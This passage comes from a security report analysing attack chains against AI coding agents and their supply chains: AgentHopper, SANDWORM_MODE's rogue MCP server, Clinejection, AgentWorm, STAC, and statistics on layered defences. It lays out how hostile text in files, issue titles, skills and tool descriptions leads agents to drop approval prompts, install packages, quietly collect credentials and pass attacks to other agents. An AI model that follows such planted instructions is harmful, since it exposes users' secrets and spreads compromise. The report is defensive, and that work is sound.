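1. A coding agent reads a file containing the hostile text and follows it.
2. The agent downloads and runs the AgentHopper program.
3. The program looks for other repositories on the developer's computer, inserts the text into their files and uploads the changes to GitHub.
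4. Another developer downloads one of those repositories. Their agent reads the text, and the cycle starts again.

Rehberger wrote one text with separate instructions for GitHub Copilot, Amp Code, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro, so the second developer didn't have to use the same agent as the first. Each set of instructions exploited a flaw in the product it targeted. In Copilot, for example, the text changed a setting so that the agent no longer asked for approval.

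AgentHopper, often called an AI virus, spreads through both a language model and an ordinary program. Its text infects the next agent, while the program finds repositories and copies the text into them. The program makes an exact copy every time, whereas Morris II depends on the model to reproduce its text correctly. AgentHopper's program also needs the developer's existing credentials and access to upload changes, so a passphrase on the developer's key, or a rule that blocks direct changes to a project's main branch, could interrupt the upload.

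Rehberger's prototype asked for his approval before it changed each repository, and the makers of all four products fixed the flaws before he published it. His demonstration shows that the attack was once possible with several real agents, but not how quickly the text would have spread among developers who hadn't agreed to take part. According to heise online's *39C3*, a report on a later talk by Rehberger, many of the individual flaws have been fixed but the fundamental problem remains.

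The security firm HiddenLayer demonstrated a related attack called CopyPasta. It hides instructions in human-readable files, where they are hard to notice, and coding agents that process those files can copy the instructions into other files. HiddenLayer calls the spread semi-autonomous.

Agents inside one company may also be able to give each other work directly. Okta describes a 2025 finding by the security firm AppOmni about ServiceNow's Now Assist, whose agents can discover one another. An attacker could use an agent with few permissions to make one with more permissions extract data. The second agent carries out the request with its own permissions, so the attacker doesn't have to steal its token.

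Some hostile text outlasts the conversation in which an agent first reads it. *Mind Viruses* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave self-spreading instructions to one of six agents working together on a coding project. An infected agent could rewrite a shared instruction file that the others read when they started, or try to persuade them in messages. In a second set-up, the researchers erased each agent's context between sessions, so the instructions could survive only in files. A shared instruction file blurs the boundary with the previous mechanism, because the model reads it as text but it also configures every agent that loads it.

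Unsafe behaviour can spread between agents in less controlled conditions too. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week laboratory study in which twenty researchers interacted with agents that had email, chat accounts, persistent memory and command-line access. The reported cases include unsafe practices passing from one agent to another. The study was exploratory and the researchers were looking for failures, so it shows that such spread can happen but not how often.

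The evidence from outside the laboratory is weak. In *We Found a Self-Replicating AI Agent Virus*, the Mycel Network claims to have found a public repository with instructions for coding agents to copy hidden text into all the code they write. The repository was presented as a way for agents to work together. It had ten stars and one fork, which suggests that few people had used it. The claim is unverified, and even if it is correct, it does not show that any agent passed the instructions on.

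## What did the fullest known chains look like?

Two cases from early 2026 come closest to combining all four steps: installation, misdirection through text, token theft and lateral movement. SANDWORM_MODE, a worm that Socket found on npm, has code for every step, but nobody has reported that all four ran on a single victim's machine. In Clinejection, someone put instructions to an AI agent in the title of a public bug report and later published an unauthorised release of the coding agent Cline. That release reached users, but investigators had to infer part of how the bug report led to it.

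### SANDWORM_MODE: a worm with its own MCP server

Socket disclosed the campaign on 20 February 2026, according to Kodem's *SANDWORM_MODE* (2026). Two npm accounts had published 19 malicious packages, all listed in Raj's *SANDWORM_MODE* (2026), an analysis for the security firm Endor Labs. Eleven imitate the names of particular programs, including three misspellings of "Claude" or "Claude Code". Most of the others have bland names that suggest a small utility. Nobody would install those by mistyping another name, so the attacker may have meant them as hidden dependencies, which the worm can add to other people's projects.

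| Step | What it needed | What it yielded | Evidence | A control that acts here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install | A developer who picks the wrong package and runs a program that loads it | Code with the user's rights | Observed on the public registry | A scanner that blocks suspicious new packages |
| First theft | Secrets in files, environment variables or an unlocked password manager | npm and GitHub tokens, cryptocurrency keys | In the code of real packages, with no named victim | Fewer long-lived secrets on the machine |
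| Delayed second stage | A package still installed after 48 to 96 hours, or a CI job | The modules for spreading and for planting the MCP server | As above | Removing the package before the delay ends |
| Spread | A working npm token, GitHub token or SSH login | Infected releases and altered repositories | In the code, with no infected outside package reported | Trusted publishing in place of long-lived tokens |
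| Rogue MCP server | An AI assistant that loads the new entry, and a model that follows its text | Secrets saved in a local file | In the code, with no obedient assistant reported | A host that asks before starting a new server |

The malware started when a program loaded the package, so blocking install scripts, a common precaution, would not have stopped it. But at least one package could not have worked. SafeDep's *npm SANDWORM_MODE Attack* found that the imitation of yargs, a popular command-line library, lacked both the malware and the file meant to supply the library's normal functions. SafeDep thinks the attacker forgot to include them.

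The analyses disagree about what data the malware sent out immediately. SC Media's *SANDWORM_MODE*, summarising Socket's findings, says the first stage sent npm tokens, GitHub tokens and cryptocurrency keys. SafeDep and CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) both describe only the cryptocurrency keys as being sent immediately, and Raj says the stolen data was sent in the second stage. If the tokens were not sent until the second stage, someone who removed the package within two days may have kept them private. That is too uncertain to rely on, and Socket advised everyone who had installed a package to replace all their npm, GitHub and CI secrets.

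The malware also searched Bitwarden, 1Password and LastPass through their command-line programs. Raj says it searched for AWS, npm and GitHub credentials, among others, but the search terms that SafeDep printed from its sample all concern cryptocurrency. The two analysts examined different packages, which may explain some of the differences. The printed list is better evidence of what the version SafeDep examined searched for.

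### The delay and the spread

On a developer's computer, the malware waits before running its second stage. In the code SafeDep examined, it checks whether the package's folder is older than 48 hours plus an extra period that varies between machines. CrowdStrike gives the full range as 48 to 96 hours. Automated sandboxes usually run a suspect package for seconds or minutes, so the second stage never appears in their reports. The delay also separates the installation from the later damage in a company's security records, and CrowdStrike warns that the gap may be longer than the company keeps those records. The malware does not wait in CI, because a build machine may exist for only one job.

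After the delay, the worm uses whatever credentials it has stolen. With an npm token, it looks up the packages the victim maintains and publishes an infected version of each, starting with the most downloaded. TeamPCP's npm worm worked similarly a month later. With a GitHub token, the worm adds a hidden dependency to the victim's repositories, along with a CI workflow that sends out their secrets. If it can't use GitHub's interface, it tries the victim's SSH login.

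It also changes the template that Git uses for new repositories. Every project the developer later creates or copies on that machine gets a hook that adds the dependency again whenever the developer saves or uploads work. Deleting the original package doesn't remove the hooks or restore the template.

The packages look fairly easy to detect before installation. Raj says Endor Labs' scanner flagged them within two to five minutes of publication. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but the signs he lists are obvious: a large obfuscated file, code that decrypts and runs it, and one author publishing several lookalikes in a short time.

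Once the malware was running, detection was much harder. CrowdStrike investigated 14 of its behaviours and found a usable signal for nine, but only two were reliable enough to show customers as alerts. The spreading was among the hardest to detect because release systems also publish packages and change repositories thousands of times a day. A company would have a better chance of stopping the spread by limiting what its tokens can publish than by watching for the malware's behaviour.

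### What the AI step added

The worm puts a small MCP server in a hidden folder and adds it to the configuration of five assistants: Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf. The server offers three tools, supposedly for indexing a project, checking code style and scanning dependencies. In all three tool descriptions, the attacker includes the same malicious instructions for the model to collect SSH keys, AWS credentials, npm settings and environment files, under the pretext of preparing to use the tool, and pass their contents to the server without telling the user.

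This gained the attacker surprisingly little, because the malware already ran with the user's rights and could open any of these files without a model that might refuse or alert the user. It did read the npm settings directly. The module that plants the server also searches environment files for the API keys of nine model providers, as Socket's researchers explain in Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026). Raj is inconsistent about the SSH keys and AWS credentials. He says the malware left these to the assistant, but he also includes them in the data that the malware packages to send before it plants the server.

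The secrets may not have left the machine either. Raj found that the server only saves what it receives to a local file, and he found no code in either stage that reads the file or sends it out. SC Media says the attacker later received the secrets with the rest of the stolen data, and CrowdStrike also says the assistants sent secrets out, but neither identifies code that would do so. Raj suggests that the feature was unfinished, or that the attacker planned to retrieve the file with another program.

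The server could still have been useful to the attacker. It has its own folder and configuration entry, so it survives the removal of the package and could collect credentials that the developer creates later. An assistant that opens a key file also attracts less attention than an unknown program would, because assistants routinely read files. CrowdStrike calls this kind of disguise "living off the AI toolchain". Both advantages depend on the attacker being able to collect the file.

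No account describes an assistant following the planted text. Raj concludes that the investigation "confirms active exploitation" of coding assistants, but he documents only a set of public packages and the code inside them. Whether an assistant would have followed the text depends heavily on the model, as the July 2026 tests of poisoned descriptions showed.

### How far the worm got

None of the analyses gives the number of infected machines. Kodem writes that the worm had "already compromised" at least 19 packages, but these were the attacker's own packages. In July, CrowdStrike still counted 19, from the same two publishers. If the worm had spread widely with stolen npm tokens, researchers would have found infected versions under other people's accounts, so it probably didn't get far on npm. The package count is weaker evidence of how far it spread in private repositories, where outsiders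 couldn't see the changes.

The attacker may have released the worm too early. One package was missing files, and the malware's module for rewriting its own code with a local language model was switched off. A related GitHub Action from the same attacker contained comments that openly described its purpose, and Socket thought it "may not have been intended for public release yet". Socket couldn't tell whether the people behind SANDWORM_MODE had written the earlier Shai-Hulud worm or were copying it.

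The code also contains a routine that would overwrite every file the user could change in their home folder if the worm could neither spread nor send out data. Raj and SafeDep both found it disabled in the samples they examined. CrowdStrike describes the routine without mentioning that it was disabled, which makes the campaign sound more destructive than it was. After Socket's warning, Cloudflare shut down the services that received the stolen data, and GitHub and npm removed the attacker's accounts and packages.

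### Clinejection: the researcher's demonstration

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an AI agent to triage issues, the public bug reports and requests on their GitHub repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and a workflow then put its title into the prompt of Anthropic's Claude, which could read files, search the web and run shell commands. Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw later that month, as he describes in *Clinejection*.

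The maintainers had taken some precautions. The job could not change the project's code, and the only secret it held directly was an Anthropic API key. The tokens for publishing Cline were in a separate workflow that released a test version every night. But both workflows used the same cache, which Willison (2026) identifies as the link that made the attack possible. Khan set out this route:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells the agent to install a helper package before continuing.
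2. The agent runs the installation, and the package's install script starts the attacker's code. The model has no chance to inspect that code first.
3. The code fills the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the genuine entries, then stores altered ones in their place.
4. The nightly release job restores the altered files and runs the attacker's code, which can now read the publishing tokens.
5. The attacker uses the tokens to publish a hostile version of Cline.

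The third step had recently become easier. Until November 2025, GitHub cleared oversized caches only once a day. It then began deleting old entries as soon as a repository exceeded its limit, which let an attacker replace them within minutes in a single job. In May, TanStack's attacker would use an altered cache to move between jobs.

The last step worked because tokens for the test version could also publish the main version. The VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, two registries for editor extensions, tie a token to the publisher rather than to a single extension. On npm, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for both versions.

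Khan tested only the start of this route, the misdirection and the installation. He made a copy of the repository, used his own API key and opened issues with hostile titles. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, installed his package in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. His account of the cache and token steps was a prediction, well supported by Cline's workflow files and his experience with the same technique in other projects.

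He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January and tried three more times to reach the company, without success. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

### Clinejection: the real attack

By then, someone else had probably taken the tokens. Khan had tested his attack in a public repository, where anyone could read the hostile titles. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found that an account called glthub-actions, spelled with an "l" in place of the first "i", had copied Khan's method. On 28 January the account opened an issue with a similar title in Cline's real repository, then closed it about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error". The issue has since disappeared from GitHub, but Bargury recovered it from a public archive. Khan told Bargury the account wasn't his.

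Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release jobs failed in an unusual way that Khan recognised as a sign of his own open-source tool for altering caches. On 10 February, a day after his disclosure, an anonymous emailer claimed to him that they had working npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline. He passed the warning on to Cline, which replied that it had replaced all its publishing credentials.

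Cline's staff had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active, according to *Post-mortem*, the company's own account (Rizwan, 2026). They checked their work on npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one. On 17 February an attacker used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

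This is the update mentioned earlier, which installed OpenClaw and contained no other changes. StepSecurity detected it 14 minutes after publication, but users downloaded it roughly 4,000 times before Cline deprecated it.

| Step | What it needed | What it yielded | Evidence | A control that acts here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile issue title | A GitHub account, and an agent with shell access that reads public issues | An installation that the maintainers never requested | Demonstrated on a copy, with a matching issue observed in the real repository | No shell access for an agent that reads public text |
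| Package install | An install script that runs automatically | Attacker's code in the triage job | Demonstrated on a copy, inferred in the real attack | Blocking install scripts |
| Move to the release job | A cache that both workflows use | Code in a job with publishing tokens | Signs of tampering observed in the real jobs | No shared cache in release jobs |
| Token theft | Long-lived tokens in that job | The right to publish Cline | The attacker later used the npm token, but the exact method of theft is unconfirmed | Short-lived tokens, and a separate publisher for test versions |
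| Unauthorised release | One token that survived the replacement | OpenClaw on users' machines | Observed | Checking that the exposed token itself no longer works |

Accounts of the timing can be misleading. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. The release appeared then, but Cline had removed the vulnerable workflow on 9 February, so if the attacker used this route, they must have got the token before that date. Bargury dates the theft to when the hostile issue appeared, at 3:51 UTC on 28 January. That is probably too early, because the nightly job ran at about 2:00 UTC, and on Khan's route the attacker could not have reached the tokens until the following night.

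Some doubt remains about the middle of the chain. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker stole the token, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the actor "reportedly" used the triage agent. None of the accounts includes a record of Claude following the January title, and Khan couldn't establish whether the cache tampering began there. Still, the copied title, the failed jobs, the email and the use of the token all fit Khan's route, and none of the accounts proposes another.

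Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug-bounty hunter, someone who looks for security flaws for rewards. The same account had tested a New Relic repository that invited such attempts, and the Cline release contained no malware. That is a reasonable reading of the payload, but publishing the release to thousands of users who hadn't agreed to a test goes well beyond reporting a flaw.

The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low. That rating fits the harm the release did but understates what the attacker's access allowed. The attacker could have put a credential stealer in the same package. If the nightly job exposed all its tokens, they could also have published a version of Cline's VS Code extension until Cline replaced the marketplace tokens on 9 February. Cline had recently announced five million installs. Its later audit found no unauthorised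 version of the extension.

In its first reply to Khan, Cline said that its production releases required a maintainer's approval. That approval protects the release workflow, but someone with a publishing token can upload directly to npm. Plate (2026), in *Supply chain attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, infers that the attacker used a long-lived token to bypass the project's trusted publishing process. According to Rizwan, Cline now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing and has no long-lived npm tokens left.

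### The two cases side by side

The attackers used the four steps in almost opposite orders. In Clinejection, the hostile text came first, and on Khan's route everything else depended on the agent following it. SANDWORM_MODE planted its hostile text only after it had tried to spread, so an assistant that refused every poisoned description would not have stopped the token theft or the worm.

| Step | SANDWORM_MODE | Clinejection |
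|---|---|---|
| Install | First: a developer chooses a malicious package | Second: the triage agent installs one. After the theft, users install the unauthorised release |
| Misdirection through text | Last: poisoned tool descriptions, with no known success | First: an issue title, which worked in Khan's tests and probably in the real attack |
| Token theft | Second: malware reads tokens directly from the machine | Fourth: code in the release job takes the publishing tokens |
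| Lateral movement | Third: stolen npm and GitHub identities, with no confirmed spread | Third: the shared cache leads from the triage job to the release job |
| Known result | 19 malicious packages, number of victims unknown | One unauthorised release, about 4,000 downloads |

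## How often do attacks combine several steps, and how often do they succeed?

SANDWORM_MODE and Clinejection show that attackers attempt long chains, but two cases aren't enough to establish how common those chains are. Two published figures cover multi-step attacks, but neither measures chains that begin with a hostile package or tool. A study by Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and Nassi counts attacks with four or more stages in a collection of prominent cases. STAC, a method of attacking agents through a series of harmless-looking tool calls, has a 91.2% success rate in tests where the attacker speaks as the agent's own user.

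### Counting stages in 36 attacks

Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and Nassi published their study of the "promptware kill chain" in January 2026. Promptware is their word for malware that works through prompts to an application's language model. They divide an attack into seven stages and apply the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from 2023 to January 2026.

One example is AgentFlayer, a demonstration from August 2025 against the code editor Cursor. The attacker submits a support ticket, which the company's software copies into its Jira tracker. Later, a developer asks Cursor to summarise the open tickets. Cursor reads the attacker's ticket through its MCP connection to Jira, searches for credentials and sends them to the attacker. If the developer has turned on automatic tool calls, no approval prompt appears.

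| Stage | What counts | In AgentFlayer |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text reaches the model | The support ticket |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to do what it would normally refuse | The ticket describes the credentials without naming them |
| Reconnaissance | The hijacked model finds out what it can reach | None |
| Persistence | The text stays where the model may read it again | The ticket remains in Jira |
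| Command and control | The attacker can send the hijacked model new instructions | None |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other data, applications or users | From the tickets to source code and local files |
| Actions on objective | The attacker achieves the goal | Stolen credentials |

By this description, AgentFlayer has five stages, as many as any attack in the collection. But it includes only two of the four steps in a full chain through an agent's tools: misdirection through a tool's output and theft of credentials. The attacker installs nothing, and the demonstration ends before anyone uses the credentials to enter another system.

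The breakdown by period is as follows:

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three | Four | Five | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 (58%) |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 15 (71%) |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 22 (61%) |

The breakdown adds up to 22 attacks with four or more stages, but the abstract gives "at least twenty-one" and the introduction gives fifteen. Fifteen is the subtotal for the latest period, so quoting it as the total leaves out 2024. The 21 looks like a slip, though a difference of one doesn't matter much. It is the number of all cases in the latest period, whatever their length. It is also the sum of the fifteen attacks with four or more stages and the six with five stages, which counts those six twice.

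The researchers describe attacks as progressing from two or three stages in 2023 to routinely having four or more, but the 2023 figure is based on only three cases. Between 2024 and the latest period, the share of attacks with four or more stages rose from 58% to 71%. If two more of the twelve attacks from 2024 had been that long, there would have been no increase. The share with five stages hardly changed, from 25% to 29%. The number of attacks with four or more stages doubled mostly because the collection grew.

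### What a fourth stage adds

Almost any successful prompt injection counts as three stages in this scheme, because the text reaches the model, the model does something it shouldn't, and the attacker benefits. The study's totals suggest that the longer attacks add one or two other stages to these three. Persistence appears in 18 cases, lateral movement in 11, and command and control in 2, for a total of 31. This matches the number of stages beyond the third across the whole collection, since 13 attacks have one extra stage and 9 have two.

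So a typical four-stage attack is an ordinary prompt injection plus one more feature, most often persistence. Persistence can be easy to achieve. The researchers count a hostile email or calendar invitation as persistent because it stays in the user's mailbox or calendar, where the assistant may retrieve it again. They also call persistence and lateral movement "standard components" of these attacks, but lateral movement appears in only 8 of the 21 latest cases.

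The number of stages in the model matters too. An earlier version of the study used a five-stage chain and reported that several attacks had completed it. After the researchers added two stages, reconnaissance and command and control, no attack completed the chain. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) breaks hostile prompts into components, maps them many-to-many to the kill chain, and notes that attacks may skip stages. Stage counts are therefore useful for describing a single attack but poorly suited to measuring a trend.

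### Why the collection gives no frequency

Brodt and his co-authors chose prominent studies and incidents, so their sample probably overrepresents long attacks. An attack that spreads between assistants or hijacks a smart home gets more attention than one that leaks a single file. To measure how often attacks have several steps, researchers would need a defined population, such as every malicious package that one registry removed in a year.

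Most of the 36 cases are also demonstrations by researchers, who may add a stage because nobody has shown it before, whereas a criminal can stop after getting a working token. At least five of the cases, including AgentHopper, are by Johann Rehberger, so his choice of projects alone could shift the totals. The demonstrations still show that these combinations worked on real products at the time.

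Hardly any of the cases begin with a hostile package or MCP server, partly because of how the researchers define promptware. The postmark-mcp and TanStack attacks, for example, wouldn't count because neither needed to inject a prompt. Clinejection would probably qualify, but it became public in February 2026.

Incident responders have data closer to a proper sample. But Mandiant's 3% share for software supply chain compromises, quoted earlier, covers only the cloud incidents Mandiant investigated. It also doesn't show how many steps each attack had or whether an AI agent took part.

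### STAC: harmless calls with a harmful result

STAC stands for Sequential Tool Attack Chaining. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *STAC*, built 483 chains of two to six tool calls in which every call except the last is harmless. Suppose an agent manages a company's files:

1. The user asks it to compress an important document to save space.
2. The user asks it to delete the original, since the archive contains a copy.
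3. The user asks it to clear out old archives, and the agent deletes the only remaining copy.

People make all three requests in ordinary work. As with the bank transfer in the ChainWatch example, the harm lies in the combination.

The researchers built these attacks automatically. One model plans the chain, and a second runs each call in the test environment and repairs those that fail. A third writes user requests that would naturally lead to the early calls. The researchers then put those requests, calls and results into the tested agent's conversation history, as if the agent had already done the work. Another model, playing the user, gets up to three turns to persuade the agent to make the last call.

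The tested agent therefore has to take only the final step. The 91.2% average is how often that step succeeds when all the earlier steps already have, not how often a whole chain succeeds. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker could forge such a history after taking over an account, which is plausible for some agent software. They acknowledge that a live test of every turn is still needed.

Final attack success rates were between 91.3% and 95.0% for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-405B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large and Mistral-Small, and 77.8% for Magistral-Small. Magistral-Small rarely refused, so its rate was apparently lower because it sometimes couldn't complete the task. The average success rate was already 80.0% on the first turn. Agents recognised and refused the malicious request in fewer than 4% of cases.

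The chain of steps accounts for only part of the full method's success rate. On 390 of the cases, the researchers also tried to get the same harmful result with one request and no prepared history. This succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full method, so in most cases the agent would have done the harmful thing for anyone who asked as the user. Some of the gap may come from extra attempts, because the full method had up to three turns.

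GPT-4.1 planned and checked the chains, played the attacker and judged the results. Running the calls in a real test environment leaves the judge less room for error, but the researchers didn't compare its verdicts with human ones. They ran each condition only once, so small differences between models or defences mean little.

### Defences against STAC

All the defences that the researchers tested work by adding text to the agent's prompt. None of them restricts what the agent can do.

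| Defence on GPT-4.1 | What it does | Success on first turn | Success by third turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the user's text so that the model can tell it from system instructions | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| Failure Modes | Lists ten kinds of unsafe behaviour to avoid | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| Summarization | Has the agent summarise the user's intent across the conversation | 79.3% | 87.0% |
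| Reasoning | Has the agent weigh harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| ToolShield | Adds safety rules derived from earlier attacks in the same environments | 68.5% | 78.1% |

The reasoning prompt cut the first-turn attack success rate by 28.8 percentage points, but most of that protection disappeared when the attacker could rephrase the request. ToolShield resisted rephrased requests better, perhaps because its rules came from attacks in the same environments. A defender facing a new attack wouldn't have that advantage. On three other models, final attack success rates were between 74.3% and 92.5% with the four prompts other than ToolShield, and no single prompt was best on all three models.

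Attackers who knew the exact defence prompt did 7 to 10 percentage points worse. They abandoned the natural flow of the conversation and tried to argue their way around the rule, for example with hypothetical framing, which the agent recognised more often. An attacker who ignored the prompt and kept using the original method would do as well as before, so this result doesn't show that publishing a defence prompt is safer.

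The results don't show how well STAC would work against controls outside the model. For example, a file system that keeps deleted files for a month would make it possible to undo the damage in the example, regardless of what the agent had agreed to do.

### The attacker in STAC is the user

In the STAC tests, the attacker sends prompts through the normal user interface, perhaps from a stolen account or on an agent that several people share. The attacker can't change a tool, write its description or put text into its output. Li and colleagues leave indirect prompt injection to future work.

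A hostile tool supplier, by contrast, can write a tool's description or return a false result, but can't speak as the user or choose what the user asks next. To get the agent to carry out the three file requests above, the supplier would need text in a description or output to trigger all three operations during an unrelated task. The model may be less likely to follow that text than the user's own words. Poisoned descriptions alone succeeded much less often in the July 2026 tests, so the 91.2% figure can't be used to estimate a supplier's success rate.

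STAC is a better model of what happens after an account takeover. Someone who has stolen a user's login could use the agent to do damage that looks like routine work. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of an espionage campaign in which the attackers split their work into small, innocent-looking tasks. The report is evidence that attackers use this tactic, but in that campaign they gave the model instructions directly.

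The attacker in the main tests also knows a lot about the target, including the available data and the initial state of the environment. In a smaller test with GPT-4.1 and two real MCP servers, one for files and one for controlling a browser, the attacker saw only the tools' input schemas and had to discover everything else. On 32 matched tasks, the full method succeeded in 35.5%, compared with 12.5% when the attacker improvised without a prepared chain, a difference of about seven tasks on one model.

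Narayan and colleagues blur this distinction when they describe STAC as combining MCP tool calls with over 90% success against GPT-4.1. That rate comes from simulated environments. On real MCP servers, the rate was 35.5%. The attacker was the user in both settings.

### From a hostile skill to other agents

The closest that any 2026 test comes to a whole chain is AgentWorm. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network. They tried three ways in: a web page, a hostile skill, and a direct message in a chat that several agents share. The skill route works like this:

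1. The attacker publishes a hostile skill on ClawHub, and an infected agent recommends it in the shared chat.
2. Another agent installs the skill and follows its setup instructions, which lead it to add the attacker's text to its own main instruction file.
3. OpenClaw loads that file at the start of the next session, and the agent carries out the attacker's instructions.
4. The agent recommends the skill to other agents it meets, without further help from the attacker.

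The 2,250 trials combined the three routes with three payloads and five language models. The payloads collected information about the machine, wasted its computing power, or fetched new instructions from the attacker. Attacks succeeded in 63% of trials overall and in 82% of those that used a skill. In separate experiments, the worm spread through up to five agents in a row. It weakened mainly when models had to reproduce the hostile text themselves and reworded it. The skill route avoids this because each agent downloads the same package.

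These rates apply to OpenClaw's default settings. Its optional sandbox stopped the attack completely, but the researchers found almost no public configurations with effective controls turned on. The attacker could send persuasive follow-up messages if an agent didn't comply at first, so not every success came on the first message.

AgentWorm covers installation, misdirection and spread in one experiment. The first of its three payloads collects environment variables, which often contain credentials, but none of the payloads uses a credential to access another account. The worm spreads through messages between agents, whereas TeamPCP and UNC6426 used stolen tokens to reach other systems.

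The other 2026 tests stop earlier:

- The *A2M* tests by Li and colleagues, a different team from STAC's, stop when the agent has leaked data, altered files or gone off course.
- *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studies tools that web pages offer to agents. An attack succeeds when the agent calls a hostile tool and task data reaches the attacker. In the test set-up the call itself sends the data, so the two events are really one step.
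- *When the Manual Lies* (2026) starts with a supplier who publishes a poisoned tool or compromises a repository. Its categories of harm are single actions, such as leaking a credential or sending an unauthorised email.

### Why the separate rates can't be combined

Multiplying the published success rates of individual steps doesn't give a reliable rate for the whole chain, because those rates come from different models, tools and attackers. For example, if a poisoned description works 20% of the time and half of token thefts yield a useful token, multiplying gives 10%. That calculation is valid only if the second rate was measured on attacks that passed the first step. The true figure would be higher if agents that follow poisoned descriptions also tend to hold unusually broad tokens, and lower if the most exposed agents run in sandboxes.

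In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) treats an attack chain built from separate laboratory results as hypothetical until someone observes the full chain. In his scenario, a widely used component contains a dormant instruction, which a later message activates in many agents at once, causing mass deletion. He found separate evidence for the parts of this chain but no public case of the full chain up to 5 August 2026.

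Whether an attack keeps spreading depends on its success rate and on how many vulnerable agents each infected agent reaches. Multiplying the two gives the average number of new infections per infected agent. At AgentWorm's 63% success rate, the worm would grow if each infected agent reached two vulnerable agents (1.26 new infections on average) and eventually die out if each reached only one (0.63).

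Matsuoka shows that an attack can spread when different kinds of agents infect each other, even if it would die out within each kind alone. Suppose each infected coding agent infects an average of 0.6 other coding agents and 0.5 email assistants, and each infected email assistant infects 0.6 other email assistants and 0.5 coding agents. Each infected agent then produces an average of 1.1 new infections, so the outbreak grows, although 0.6 would be too few to sustain it within either group. Matsuoka's own example, which also uses made-up inputs, has a growth factor of 1.092, which falls to 0.381 when controls limit contact with outside agents and stop hostile text from persisting. Testing only one kind of agent could therefore miss an attack that spreads in a company network with several kinds.

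A fuller test would start with a hostile package or tool description and end with the attack using a planted token to enter a second system and trying to continue from there. It would record how many attempts succeed at each step, on current models and with realistic permissions. Current models matter because the July 2026 tests found large differences between them. None of the eight models in STAC is from 2026, and Zhang and colleagues first published AgentWorm in March. Dehghantanha has proposed measures that would suit such a test, including "privilege escalation distance" and the time taken to contain an attack, but the accompanying test harness is still only a concept.

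## Why does one fix rarely stop a chain?

Nobody has measured how often full chains succeed, but made-up numbers can still show how controls at different steps combine. Suppose a chain has four steps, and each succeeds with probability 0.8 if the previous one did. The whole chain then succeeds 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41% of the time. One strong control that cuts a single step to 0.1 would lower that to about 5%, while four weak controls, each halving a different step to 0.4, would lower it to about 3%.

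| Controls (illustrative figures) | Attacker needs all four steps | Attacker can skip the step with the strong control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 51% |
| One strong control | 5.1% | 51% |
| Four weak controls that fail independently | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Four weak controls that work or fail together | 20% | 26% |

If the attacker needs every step, the strong control and the independent weak ones give similar results, and their ranking depends on the chosen numbers. A strong control that cut the attacker's chance of passing its step to 0.05 would do exactly as well as the four weak ones. The weak controls do better when the attacker can bypass the strong one, as attackers often can, because no other control is left to stop them. For example, a perfect defence against prompt injection would have stopped neither postmark-mcp nor SANDWORM_MODE's token theft.

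A 2.6% success rate is still useful to an attacker with many targets. If a hostile package reached 1,000 machines that each had the four independent controls, the attack would succeed on about 26 of them.

The last row shows the limit of layering controls. If each weak control blocks its step completely half the time and the four fail independently, an attacker gets past all of them one time in sixteen. But if a single cause switches them all off together, the attacker gets past them half the time and the chain succeeds 20% of the time, the same as with only one weak control.

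### Controls that fail together

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the usual advice: "No single-layer defense is sufficient", so developers should combine independent controls at different layers. But independence is hard to get. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that see the same input. If the first lets through a share p₁ of attacks and the second a share p₂, the share that gets past both is

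p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. When ρ is 0, the second term disappears and multiplying the two rates gives the right answer. When ρ is positive, the layers tend to miss the same attacks, and multiplying makes the pair look safer than it is.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this for checks that inspect an agent's actions before they run. The test set had 1,119 proposed actions, and a correct check would block 560 of them. One check was a list of 174 fixed text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges.

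| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Both would miss if independent | Both actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one of those judges | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 for the two judges. Yang also calculates that the two judges together were equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, while the rules and one judge together were equivalent to about two.

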